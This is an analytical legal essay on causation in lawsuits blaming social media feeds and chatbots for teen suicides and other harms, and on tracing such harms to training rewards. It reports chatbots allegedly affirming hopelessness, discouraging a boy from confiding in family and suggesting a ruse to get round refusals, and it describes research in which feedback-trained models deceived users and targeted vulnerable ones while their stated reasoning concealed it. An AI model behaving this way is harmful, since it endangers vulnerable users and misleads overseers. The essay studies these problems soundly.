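In October 2022 the coroner wrote to the government, Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter about preventing future deaths (Walker, *Molly Russell*, 2022). LBC reported that he wanted the companies to separate children's content from adults' and to review the algorithms that supply it. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act the following year. Since July 2025 the Act has required services to prevent children from encountering posts that encourage suicide or self-harm. A regulator can enforce that rule without proving what caused any particular child's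 death.

### When a recommendation is TikTok's own speech

Nylah Anderson, a 10-year-old from Pennsylvania, died in 2021 after trying to copy a "Blackout Challenge" video. Her mother sued, alleging that TikTok's algorithm had put at least one such video on Nylah's For You Page, the feed TikTok chooses for each user, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit* (2024). A trial judge dismissed the suit under Section 230.

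In August 2024 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, revived most of the lawsuit in *Anderson v. TikTok*. The court reasoned that if curating other people's posts is a platform's own expression, as *Moody* suggests, then TikTok was speaking for itself when it recommended the video, so Section 230 did not apply. The judges suggested that Section 230 might have applied if Nylah had found the video by searching for it.

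This ruling is the most favorable appellate decision for plaintiffs who blame ranking. It covers what Judge Gonzalez Rogers protected, and Judge Kuhl had struck similar challenge-video allegations a month earlier. But the Third Circuit decided only that TikTok could be sued, not that the recommendation had caused Nylah's death.

Causation looks easier to prove in *Anderson* than in most of these cases. If Nylah would not otherwise have come across the challenge, the recommendation was a but-for cause. Challenge videos are meant to be copied, so a court could hardly call it extraordinary that a 10-year-old copied one. TikTok's best reply is probably that the challenge is older than the internet and that Nylah might have heard of it at school.

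The case is weaker evidence against the engagement objective. Her mother did not need to prove compulsive use, because one video was enough. TikTok could also have prevented the death by filtering out challenge videos while still ranking everything else for engagement.

The court's reasoning has little support, even among people who like the result. McBrien's *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (2024), written for EPIC, agrees that Section 230 should not bar claims about TikTok's own design but objects to the court's reasoning. If a recommendation is TikTok's speech, TikTok can claim First Amendment protection for it, a defense it had not raised in the appeal. Cahill's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect Social* (2025), a law firm's client note, reports that a growing list of courts had disagreed with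 *Anderson* by October 2025.

### The Buffalo shooting

In May 2022 a teenager who believed that non-white people were deliberately replacing white people murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo. Survivors and relatives sued Meta, Google, Reddit and other companies in New York. They alleged that engagement-driven recommendations had addicted the teenager, isolated him and fed him racist material.

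A divided appeals court dismissed the claims in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* in July 2025. Lindley (2025), writing for the court, held that ranking is publishing and that Section 230 protects it. He described the companies' position as "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose", because if *Anderson* were right and the recommendations were the companies' own speech, the First Amendment would protect them instead.

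The plaintiffs' description of the engagement objective hurt their case. Lindley thought that the question *Moody* left open, about feeds that respond "solely" to users' behavior, did not arise, because the complaints said that the companies chose material to maximize the shooter's engagement. That reasoning is strange, since a system usually maximizes engagement by learning from what people do. The allegation therefore makes the feed more like those in the question *Moody* left open.

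The court also rejected the theory that addiction caused the murders regardless of content. Lindley wrote that the plaintiffs could not plausibly claim the shooter would have killed anyone if he had become addicted to cooking tutorials or cat videos. This is surely true, and it makes the racist posts a but-for cause. But the feed could also be a but-for cause, if he became a murderer only because it kept him reading for months.

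The cat videos are more relevant to foreseeability. A company that builds a compulsive feed can expect teenagers to lose sleep, whatever they watch, but it has much less reason to expect a murder. Lindley held that even a claim based purely on addiction would fail because the shooter's crime broke the causal chain.

Two judges dissented. Justice Nowak quoted the shooter's diary, in which he called himself "a literal addict to my phone" and complained that he was still awake at 2 a.m. Nowak thought the plaintiffs could sue over notifications, weak parental controls and obstacles to deleting an account without blaming any post. The diary is better evidence of compulsive use than most plaintiffs have, but it connects the shooter's phone use only to lost sleep. A court would have to infer the connection to the shooting.

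On appeal, Everytown Law's *Brief for Plaintiffs Appellants* (2026) argued that the platforms were addictive regardless of content and that the families had adequately alleged proximate cause. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) proposed a compromise on Section 230, under which the statute would protect a company that only amplifies speech, but not one whose design contributes to the harm in some other way.

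New York's highest court ruled against the families 4 to 3 on November 23, 2026. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, explains that the majority rejected the claims against Meta, Google and Reddit without relying on Section 230, holding that the shooter's acts were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain as a matter of law". It dismissed the claims against Discord, Twitch, Amazon and 4chan because the complaints never identified those services' addictive features.

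A footnote limits the ruling to cases in which the features allegedly harmed a shooter and not the plaintiffs. Judge Caitlin Halligan, who supplied the fourth vote, agreed with the dissenters that the families had properly alleged a negligent or defective design. She had "little doubt" that a plaintiff could connect a platform's design to harm to young users' mental health, but she could not accept extending that connection to a carefully planned massacre. She also worried that if a correlation between social media use and some kind of harmful act were enough, companies could be liable for almost anything their users did.

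Peltz (2026) reported in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* that the dissenters thought the case should go forward and relied partly on the diary. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for one victim's family, was considering the family's options.

*Patterson* is therefore worse for plaintiffs on foreseeability than it was a month earlier, but less harmful to them on ranking, because the state's top court has not endorsed the lower court's view that Section 230 protects engagement-driven recommendations. A New York teenager who sues over her own depression can still argue that Section 230 does not protect them. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide are somewhere between her position and that of the *Patterson* plaintiffs, because the app allegedly harmed the person who died, but her own act was the last step before her death.

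### When the company's own model writes the words

In all of these cases, strangers made the harmful posts. But a chatbot's replies come from a model the company trained, so the company cannot blame another author.

The first prominent case was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The company runs Character.AI, an app on which people talk with invented characters. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had become deeply attached to one of them before he died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia's complaint says that he withdrew from his family, lost sleep and kept finding ways to use the app after his parents took his phone away. In the last exchange the complaint quotes, the character urged him to "come home" to her.

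The words are ambiguous, which matters for causation. The mother says they encouraged her son to die, but a model playing an affectionate character could also have produced them without detecting the danger. That would hardly excuse the company, since a careful designer might ask why an app for teenagers continued a romantic exchange with a boy who had talked about suicide. But the fault would then lie in the app's design rather than in a message that somebody intended.

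In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product only so far as the claims arose from its defects, not from the ideas or expressions in it. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of alleged defects such as the lack of age checks. This resembles Judge Kuhl's view that a company can be liable for a feature that leads a user to harmful content. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no jury decided what had caused Sewell's death.

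### What Adam Raine's parents allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. He had started by using ChatGPT for homework. According to the complaint, he later confided in it about suicide, and its replies discouraged him from letting his family see how unwell he was and offered to help him write a note. The parents blame four choices by the company:

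| Alleged choice | Alleged effect | What Adam's life should be compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Designing for engagement | Replies invited him to keep talking, and he wrote far more each day | A chatbot that ended conversations about self-harm |
| Agreeableness | It affirmed his hopeless thoughts | One that disagreed and pressed him to get help |
| Memory across conversations | It seemed to know him better than his family did | One with memory switched off for minors |
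| Rushed testing | OpenAI missed failures that occur in long conversations | A launch after the full planned testing |

The allegation about testing is the hardest to connect to the death, though it is the easiest to understand. The parents say that OpenAI squeezed months of safety evaluation into a week to launch its GPT-4o model before a Google event. If so, a jury might well find the company careless. The jury would still have to decide that longer testing would have found the fault, that OpenAI would then have fixed it, and that the fix would have saved Adam.

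In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. If a company encourages people to keep talking, and its safeguards weaken as they do, its pursuit of engagement can contribute to a death even if no particular reply was written to hold the user's attention. This argument requires evidence that OpenAI's choices lengthened Adam's conversations.

The parents say their son went from sending a few dozen messages a day in January 2025 to about 300 in April, and that the share mentioning self-harm rose from 1.6 percent to 17 percent. The chatbot may have been making him worse, but both figures would also have risen if he was getting worse for other reasons and had nobody else to talk to at night. The complaint says OpenAI's automatic moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, so the company had a way of noticing.

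### Prior illness, misuse and safeguards

OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025. It denied having caused Adam's death and made three main arguments about the facts.

OpenAI said that Adam had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. This is its most serious argument, because he might have died anyway. The worldwide suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, one would expect about 72,000 suicides a year among 800 million people, roughly the number who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025, even if it had no effect on them. Some of those people would have told ChatGPT how they felt, so a conversation about suicide before a death doesn't prove that the conversation caused it.

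But as in K.G.M.'s case, a prior illness is not a complete defense, and encouragement is most dangerous to someone already thinking about dying. The Raines also have better evidence than a family in a feed case, because the transcript shows what the boy was thinking and how the chatbot answered him, while a log of posts shows only what a girl saw.

OpenAI's second argument was that Adam had misused ChatGPT. Its terms barred minors from using it without a parent's consent, and barred all users from using it for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. In California, misuse generally defeats a product liability claim only if the maker could not have foreseen it. OpenAI could easily have foreseen that a 16-year-old would use a free homework tool without asking his parents. The Raines also say that ChatGPT suggested the false reason Adam gave to get around its refusals.

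Third, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis lines and people he trusted. A jury could reasonably count this in the company's favor, since it shows that safeguards existed and often worked. But it also means that the system detected the danger more than 100 times and then continued the conversation, which makes it very hard to call his death unforeseeable.

Foreseeability should be even harder to dispute in later cases. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people a week.

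*Nally* may be more useful to OpenAI, which could argue that a chatbot, like a pastor, is not a therapist and has no control over the person it talks to. The families could reply that the pastors failed to prevent a suicide, whereas ChatGPT allegedly helped bring one about. The law is generally stricter with people who make a danger worse than with those who fail to stop it.

### Section 230 and free speech when the model is the author

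Section 230 is a much weaker defense for chatbots. The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information. A model that composes a new sentence seems to be creating it, even though it learned from other people's writing and is answering a user's prompt. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss Garcia's claims. OpenAI reportedly listed it among its defenses in the Raine case. The defense would be more plausible if a chatbot repeated a web page word for word, or if a user had written a character's harmful lines.

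Without Section 230, the entanglement argument is much weaker. The Raines do not have to separate the effect of ChatGPT's design from the effect of its words, because OpenAI is responsible for both.

The First Amendment matters more as a result. Character Technologies compared its characters' lines to dialogue in films and video games, and argued that users have a right to receive them. Judge Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She thought words chosen by a statistical model might lack the human expression that the First Amendment protects. Other judges may well disagree, because people read a chatbot's replies as language and learn from them.

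Even if the output is speech, two older California cases suggest that First Amendment protection has limits. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), parents blamed an Ozzy Osbourne album for their son's suicide. An appeals court rejected the suit because the First Amendment protected the songs and the son's death was not a foreseeable result of releasing them. The court distinguished *Weirum* partly because the radio station in that case had interacted live with particular listeners and urged them to act. A chatbot that answers one boy's messages at night also interacts live with a particular person, so it is much more like the station than the album.

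### The cases in San Francisco

OpenAI faces 33 coordinated lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three of them in October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026.

Mathias had used ChatGPT since 2023, at first for schoolwork and questions about his faith. The suit alleges that after he mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, the chatbot acted as a philosophy mentor and made dark remarks designed to deepen his engagement. When he began to talk about suicide, it allegedly romanticized ancient deaths and did not end the conversation or alert anyone.

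In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, Mathias's father says that "eudaimonia", a Greek word for a flourishing life, and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. The count shows that the theme was persistent, but it is weak evidence of an engagement objective, because a chatbot built only to answer questions would also use those words with a boy reading the Stoics. The alleged response to his suicidal messages is a stronger basis for the claim, as is his father's statement that Mathias would not have touched ChatGPT had he known of the risk, which supports a claim for failure to warn.

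OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If a court agrees, the families would lose their strict product liability claims, which do not require proof that the company was careless. That would weaken the families' cases, but K.G.M. won without such claims.

State governments have also begun to sue, and they do not have to explain any one death. Eight attorneys general announced suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and many of their claims resemble those that Meta had just settled, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

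A family can also win a chatbot case without proving anything about engagement. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly gave her a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. Following medical advice is not extraordinary, so superseding cause should be a weak defense. The alleged fault is that the advice was dangerous, and it would have been just as dangerous from a model not designed to keep her talking.

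## Tracing a harm to an AI model's training objective

A family that blames a chatbot's optimization for engagement has to examine how the chatbot was trained, unlike a plaintiff who sues over a feed. A feed's ranking formula runs every time someone opens the app, so an expert who has the weights can calculate what it favored. A chatbot usually has no such formula running when it generates a response. Its developers used a score during training to adjust billions of numerical settings, and the score affects the chatbot's responses only through those settings.

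The family's claim has four links:

1. The company chose a training objective, meaning the score or reward that training pushes the model to increase.
2. The objective produced a behavior, such as agreeing with whatever the user says.
3. The behavior reached this user, in replies from the version he was using.
4. Those replies contributed to his injury.

Company records can prove the first link, and conversation logs can prove much of the third. The fourth is a medical question like the one in K.G.M.'s case. The second link is the new problem, but in one respect it is easier to prove than anything in the social media cases, because a developer can train the same model twice and change one thing, an experiment that is impossible with a child's upbringing.

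### Three meanings of "objective"

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and then to imitate good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Later they often use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scoring system is often a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which replies people will prefer.

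The "objective" can mean the aim the company wrote down, the reward its computers calculated, or the habit the model learned, and these can be quite different. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Their request did not mention flattery, but the criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", and those for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A company that trained on these criteria could truthfully say that it had only asked for a supportive chatbot.

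A model can also learn a habit that its developer did not mean to reward. OpenAI once rewarded its models for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The reward happened to favor metaphors about goblins, and the models began to use them often.

A plaintiff who alleges negligence need not show that the company wanted the model's harmful behavior, but her evidence must fit the meaning of "objective" she relies on. A memo about "helping users thrive" is evidence of the company's written aim. An expert needs the reward code and its weights to determine what training rewarded, and has to test the model to determine what it does.

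### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented public case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and users complained almost immediately that it flattered them. It also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Researchers call this excessive agreeableness sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

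In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on May 2, it wrote that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

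An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a reply that corrects the user scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.3 on predicted thumbs-up, while a reply that agrees scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary reward counts for 80 percent of the total and predicted thumbs-up for the rest, the correction scores higher, 0.70 to 0.66. If the primary reward counts for 70 percent, the agreeable reply scores higher, 0.69 to 0.65. Knowing that a company used thumbs-up data is therefore not enough to tell which reply training favored. OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave to each reward.

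OpenAI was also careful about causation. It called its explanation an early assessment, wrote that each change "may have played a part", and said that user feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift. A jury could reasonably give this informed opinion weight, because it comes from the people with the best access to the evidence and is against the company's own interest. But OpenAI has not publicly tested the diagnosis, for example by retraining the model without the new signal.

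Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a firmer account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that teams examined the update's components and found that the problem came from giving too much weight in training to exchanges users liked. They do not say how the teams ruled out the other components.

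The pre-launch tests are better evidence of carelessness than of causation. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of the tests it required for a launch measured sycophancy. In a live comparison with a small group of users, people preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

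The daily-return figure complicates the second link. According to the public accounts, OpenAI used it to compare finished versions, not as part of the reward. But a company that trains several versions and releases the one that brings people back most often is also optimizing for return visits. Retraining HH without the thumbs-up signal would not undo that choice. A full comparison would have to include the version OpenAI would have released if it had ignored how often people came back.

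The withdrawal of HH does not provide a clean before-and-after test either. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, soon included among the updates he called too sycophantic. The two versions also differed in more than the reward. HH was in general use for only a few days, and it cannot explain a crisis that began before then. Adam Raine, for instance, died two weeks before its release, so his parents' evidence has to concern the versions he used.

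### Experiments that train on users' reactions

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had warned about this kind of reward the year before. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), they took a small model that its developer had trained for safety and trained it further on ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through and to encourage drug use in users who wanted encouragement. When only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognize them and gave the advice mainly to them.

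Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change. Adding safety examples to the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Reading the model's written reasoning would not have exposed the problem either, because it almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. Good average safety scores therefore don't rebut a claim that a model harmed one vulnerable person. However, the experiment used only simulated users, and the researchers decided which of them would reward bad advice. It shows that a model can learn to target people, but it doesn't measure how often commercial chatbots do so.

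In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta trained three versions of a large model identically, except for the weight on a reward that predicted whether a user would give a reply a "Love" reaction (a heart). It then randomly assigned users of its chatbot to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on the Love reward | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
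|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | Up 9.7% | Down 4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | Up 28% | Down 16% | 2.8% |

This is the clearest public demonstration of the second link in a chatbot that people were using. Only the weight differed, so the weight very probably caused the changes. The 28 percent increase is small in absolute terms, because users gave a heart to only about one message in 1,000. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, the uses most like those in the lawsuits.

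The habit the model learned makes the plaintiffs' argument harder. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the model learned to say goodbye. It asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the most heavily optimized version sometimes said "bye" in turn after turn. Because a reward for approval made this chatbot more likely to end conversations, the words "trained on user feedback" don't show that a company trained its chatbot to keep people talking.

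The Love reward also sometimes penalized proper refusals, which matters for conversations about self-harm. People seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused them. Han and colleagues used a separate safety reward to counteract the penalty, but safety scores still fell somewhat.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a much smaller effect with a different reward. They trained a small model 40 times, twice for each of 20 values. One run in each pair used grading criteria that emphasized the value, and the other used criteria that suppressed it. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately with users in 39.88 percent of tests, against 36.93 percent for the models trained to suppress them. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Yet the difference accounts for only about 7 percent of the inappropriate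 agreement in the models trained to emphasize the values. The researchers had also chosen values that seemed likely to produce inappropriate agreement. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went both ways.

An expert therefore cannot borrow an effect size from one company's training and apply it to another's.

### When the habit is older than the reward

A company may reply that its model already flattered people before training began to reward it for approval. One way to check is to test the versions that developers save after each stage of training.

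*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports sycophancy scores at different training stages for three openly documented models, using three tests. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, each model's score was already at least 92 percent of its score after training on human preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. For one model, the largest increase on a test of agreeing with users' opinions came in a final stage that rewarded answers a computer could check, which has no obvious connection with approval.

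This is good evidence against assuming that preference training is always to blame, but a much weaker defense for a particular product. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and none was trained on the daily reactions of hundreds of millions of users. They also learned partly by imitating answers from larger commercial models, which had been through preference training themselves. An approval reward at one company may therefore have indirectly influenced another company's model, though Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not trace this.

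Part of the disagreement comes from treating sycophancy as one behavior. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saved versions from five model families and separated two kinds. Every model that had only learned to predict text already gave weight to claims the user included in the question. Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent from those models but present in every version with later training. They also point out that a version may change its answers less often because it was initially more confident in them, even if the user's opinion influences it just as much.

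A plaintiff should define the behavior narrowly. If a chatbot told a man to see a doctor and dropped the advice when he objected, the later stages of training are a plausible source. If it accepted a false belief in his first message, the company has a better argument that the behavior came from ordinary text in its training data.

Comparing saved versions of a model shows when a behavior appeared, but a single training stage can change the data, the method and the reward at once. To isolate the reward's effect, somebody has to rerun the stage without it.

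### Scoring the harmful reply

Showing that a model had a habit before reward training is not a complete defense, because the reward can strengthen an existing habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that, in an idealized model, training makes agreement more common when agreeable replies tend to receive higher rewards than the model's other replies to the same prompt.

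The simplest case is one in which every harmful reply scores higher than every other reply by the same amount, d. Let p be the harmful share before reward training, and b the strength of the training. The share afterwards is

p × e^(bd) / (1 − p + p × e^(bd))

If bd is 1.45, a harmful share of 2 percent becomes 8 percent, and a share of 0.1 percent becomes about 0.4 percent. A share of zero stays zero. The company can therefore be right that the model had the habit before training with the reward, and the plaintiff can also be right that the reward roughly quadrupled the harmful share.

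Shapira and colleagues then measured real reward models. For each of many questions in which the user stated a mistaken belief, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeable replies had the higher average score. When they selected the highest-scoring reply from a growing number of candidates, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others, as the average scores had predicted.

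In three collections of human ratings that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, people preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and often when the user was right. An expert therefore can't assume that training on ratings rewarded flattery, and needs the scores for the conversation in dispute. To get them, the expert would run the company's saved reward model on that conversation, once with the harmful reply and once with each of several safer ones. A higher score for the harmful reply would show that this reward favored replies like it, but not that the final model would have behaved differently without that reward.

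A low reward score would not clear the company, because a habit rewarded in one kind of conversation can spread to others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. The Nerdy reward scored replies with creature words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked. But during training, such words increased by nearly the same proportion in replies without the Nerdy instructions, where the reward did not apply, as in replies with them. The next model also used creature words, and OpenAI found many examples in that model's training data. A reward could therefore affect a user even if it was never applied to his kind of conversation.

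The investigation shows that a company with good records can trace a model's small habit to one reward. That habit, mentioning goblins, was unusually easy to count. Messages that discourage someone from confiding in his family are harder to count because they can be worded in many ways.

### Tracing the training data

Another approach is to look for the training examples the model learned the behavior from. An influence estimate approximates how much the probability of a particular reply would change if training had given one example slightly more weight. Exact answers would require retraining the model once for every example, so experts have to use approximations, which can be poor for large models.

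Yang and colleagues used a cruder method. They found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished agreeing with a user from disagreeing, confirmed that strengthening it could make the models more sycophantic, and measured how strongly each training dataset produced it. In all three model families, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning. The researchers warn that a high score does not prove a dataset caused the sycophancy, since a dataset can produce the pattern without having taught the model the behavior.

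The method is also limited in reinforcement learning, where plaintiffs most need it. During this stage the model generates the replies it trains on, and the public records of these models include only the prompts and rewards. Unless a company saves the replies, nobody can examine them afterwards.

### Replaying a conversation

Suppose a man was injured after a chatbot told him to stop taking his medication. An expert restores the version the man used and gives it the same instructions, stored memories and earlier messages. Because its replies vary from one run to the next, the expert has it write the next reply 1,000 times. Eight percent of the replies contain the harmful advice. The company then repeats the last stage of training without the user-feedback reward. The retrained model gives the advice in 2 percent of 1,000 replies.

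The share of harmful replies attributable to the reward is (8 − 2) / 8, or 75 percent. This is the formula for specific causation with a relative risk of 4. Allowing for sampling error, the share is between about 60 and 85 percent, so the reward was more likely than not a but-for cause of the reply. With only 100 replays of each model, the same percentages would be compatible with no difference between the models. Two training runs with identical settings can also produce somewhat different models, so the expert should repeat the training several times.

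The right comparison model depends on what the company did wrong. If the company was careless to use the reward at all, the comparison should be a model trained without it, but if it was careless only in weighting the reward too heavily, the comparison should keep the reward at a reasonable weight. This choice makes a large difference in the figures from Han and colleagues. Of the replies containing "bye" from Meta's most heavily optimized version, about 74 percent were attributable to having the reward, but only 29 percent to setting its weight at 0.3 instead of 0.1.

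Even a perfect replay would prove only the second link. It cannot show why the company chose the reward or whether a careful company would have chosen it too. A jury would need evidence like the testers' doubts about HH to decide those questions.

The third link depends on the man's records. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user placed before the question. A matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 to 21.4 points across models. Someone else's profile made little difference. An expert who replays the conversation without the man's stored memories might therefore find much less inappropriate agreement than he encountered. The company could also argue that its memory feature, not the reward, was responsible, although both could be but-for causes, just as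 a feed's ranking and its posts can both be.

The claim can fail on the fourth link alone. Suppose that among 100 people in the man's condition, five would be injured after an ordinary reply and seven after the harmful one. The chance that the harmful reply caused his injury is then two in seven, or 29 percent. Multiplying by 75 percent gives a 21 percent chance that the reward caused his injury. If the harmful reply instead raised the number injured from five to 20, the chance that the reward caused his injury would be 56 percent, enough for him to win.

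None of these training experiments measured anyone's health. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. As in the research on social media, poor outcomes may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse. A transcript helps here. If a man writes that he has stopped his medication because of the chatbot's last reply, his message is better evidence of cause than any average.

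### The records a court would need

To carry out these tests, an expert needs more than emails:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Reward code, weights and training settings for each version | Shows what training rewarded |
| The reward models themselves | Lets an expert score the harmful reply |
| Saved versions of the model from before and after each stage | Allows comparison and retraining |
| Training data, including replies written during reinforcement learning and their scores | Shows where a habit grew |
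| Test results for every candidate, including those the company did not release | Shows how the company chose |
| The user's conversations, with the version, hidden instructions and stored memories in force at the time | Allows a faithful replay |
| Staff warnings and the reasons for launch decisions | Proves the first link and knowledge of the danger |

The hidden instructions are easy to overlook. OpenAI changed them late on a Sunday to reduce HH's flattery, before withdrawing the model. A replay using Monday's instructions could therefore misrepresent what someone saw on Saturday, even though the model had not changed.

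The social media cases suggest that families can get much of this, since plaintiffs there obtained records of engagement targets and launch debates, along with some test results, despite disputes over legal privilege. AI companies will surely say that their weights and training data are trade secrets, but a judge could let a neutral expert run the tests on the company's own computers. Other people's conversations in the training data would need protection too.

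The most serious gap in the social media record was the experiments that nobody ran. No court can now find out how a girl would have fared in 2019 on an Instagram without like counts. With a chatbot, an expert can still run the missing experiment on the second link years later if the files survive. Each training run by Han and colleagues used 256 high-end chips for one to two days, which would cost roughly $18,000 to $37,000 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. Repeating the last stage of training for one of today's largest models would cost far more, and retraining one from the beginning would rarely be practical.

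Preserving evidence therefore matters more than it did in the feed cases. American litigants generally have to keep relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, but a company may already have routinely deleted an old version of the model. California's rule on destroyed evidence covers only deliberate destruction, and the EU's presumption about undisclosed evidence covers the defect but not the causal link. A family's lawyer would do well to ask for the saved model, the reward models and the user's stored memories in the first letter to the company, because emails are easier for a jury to understand but can't be used to retrain a model.
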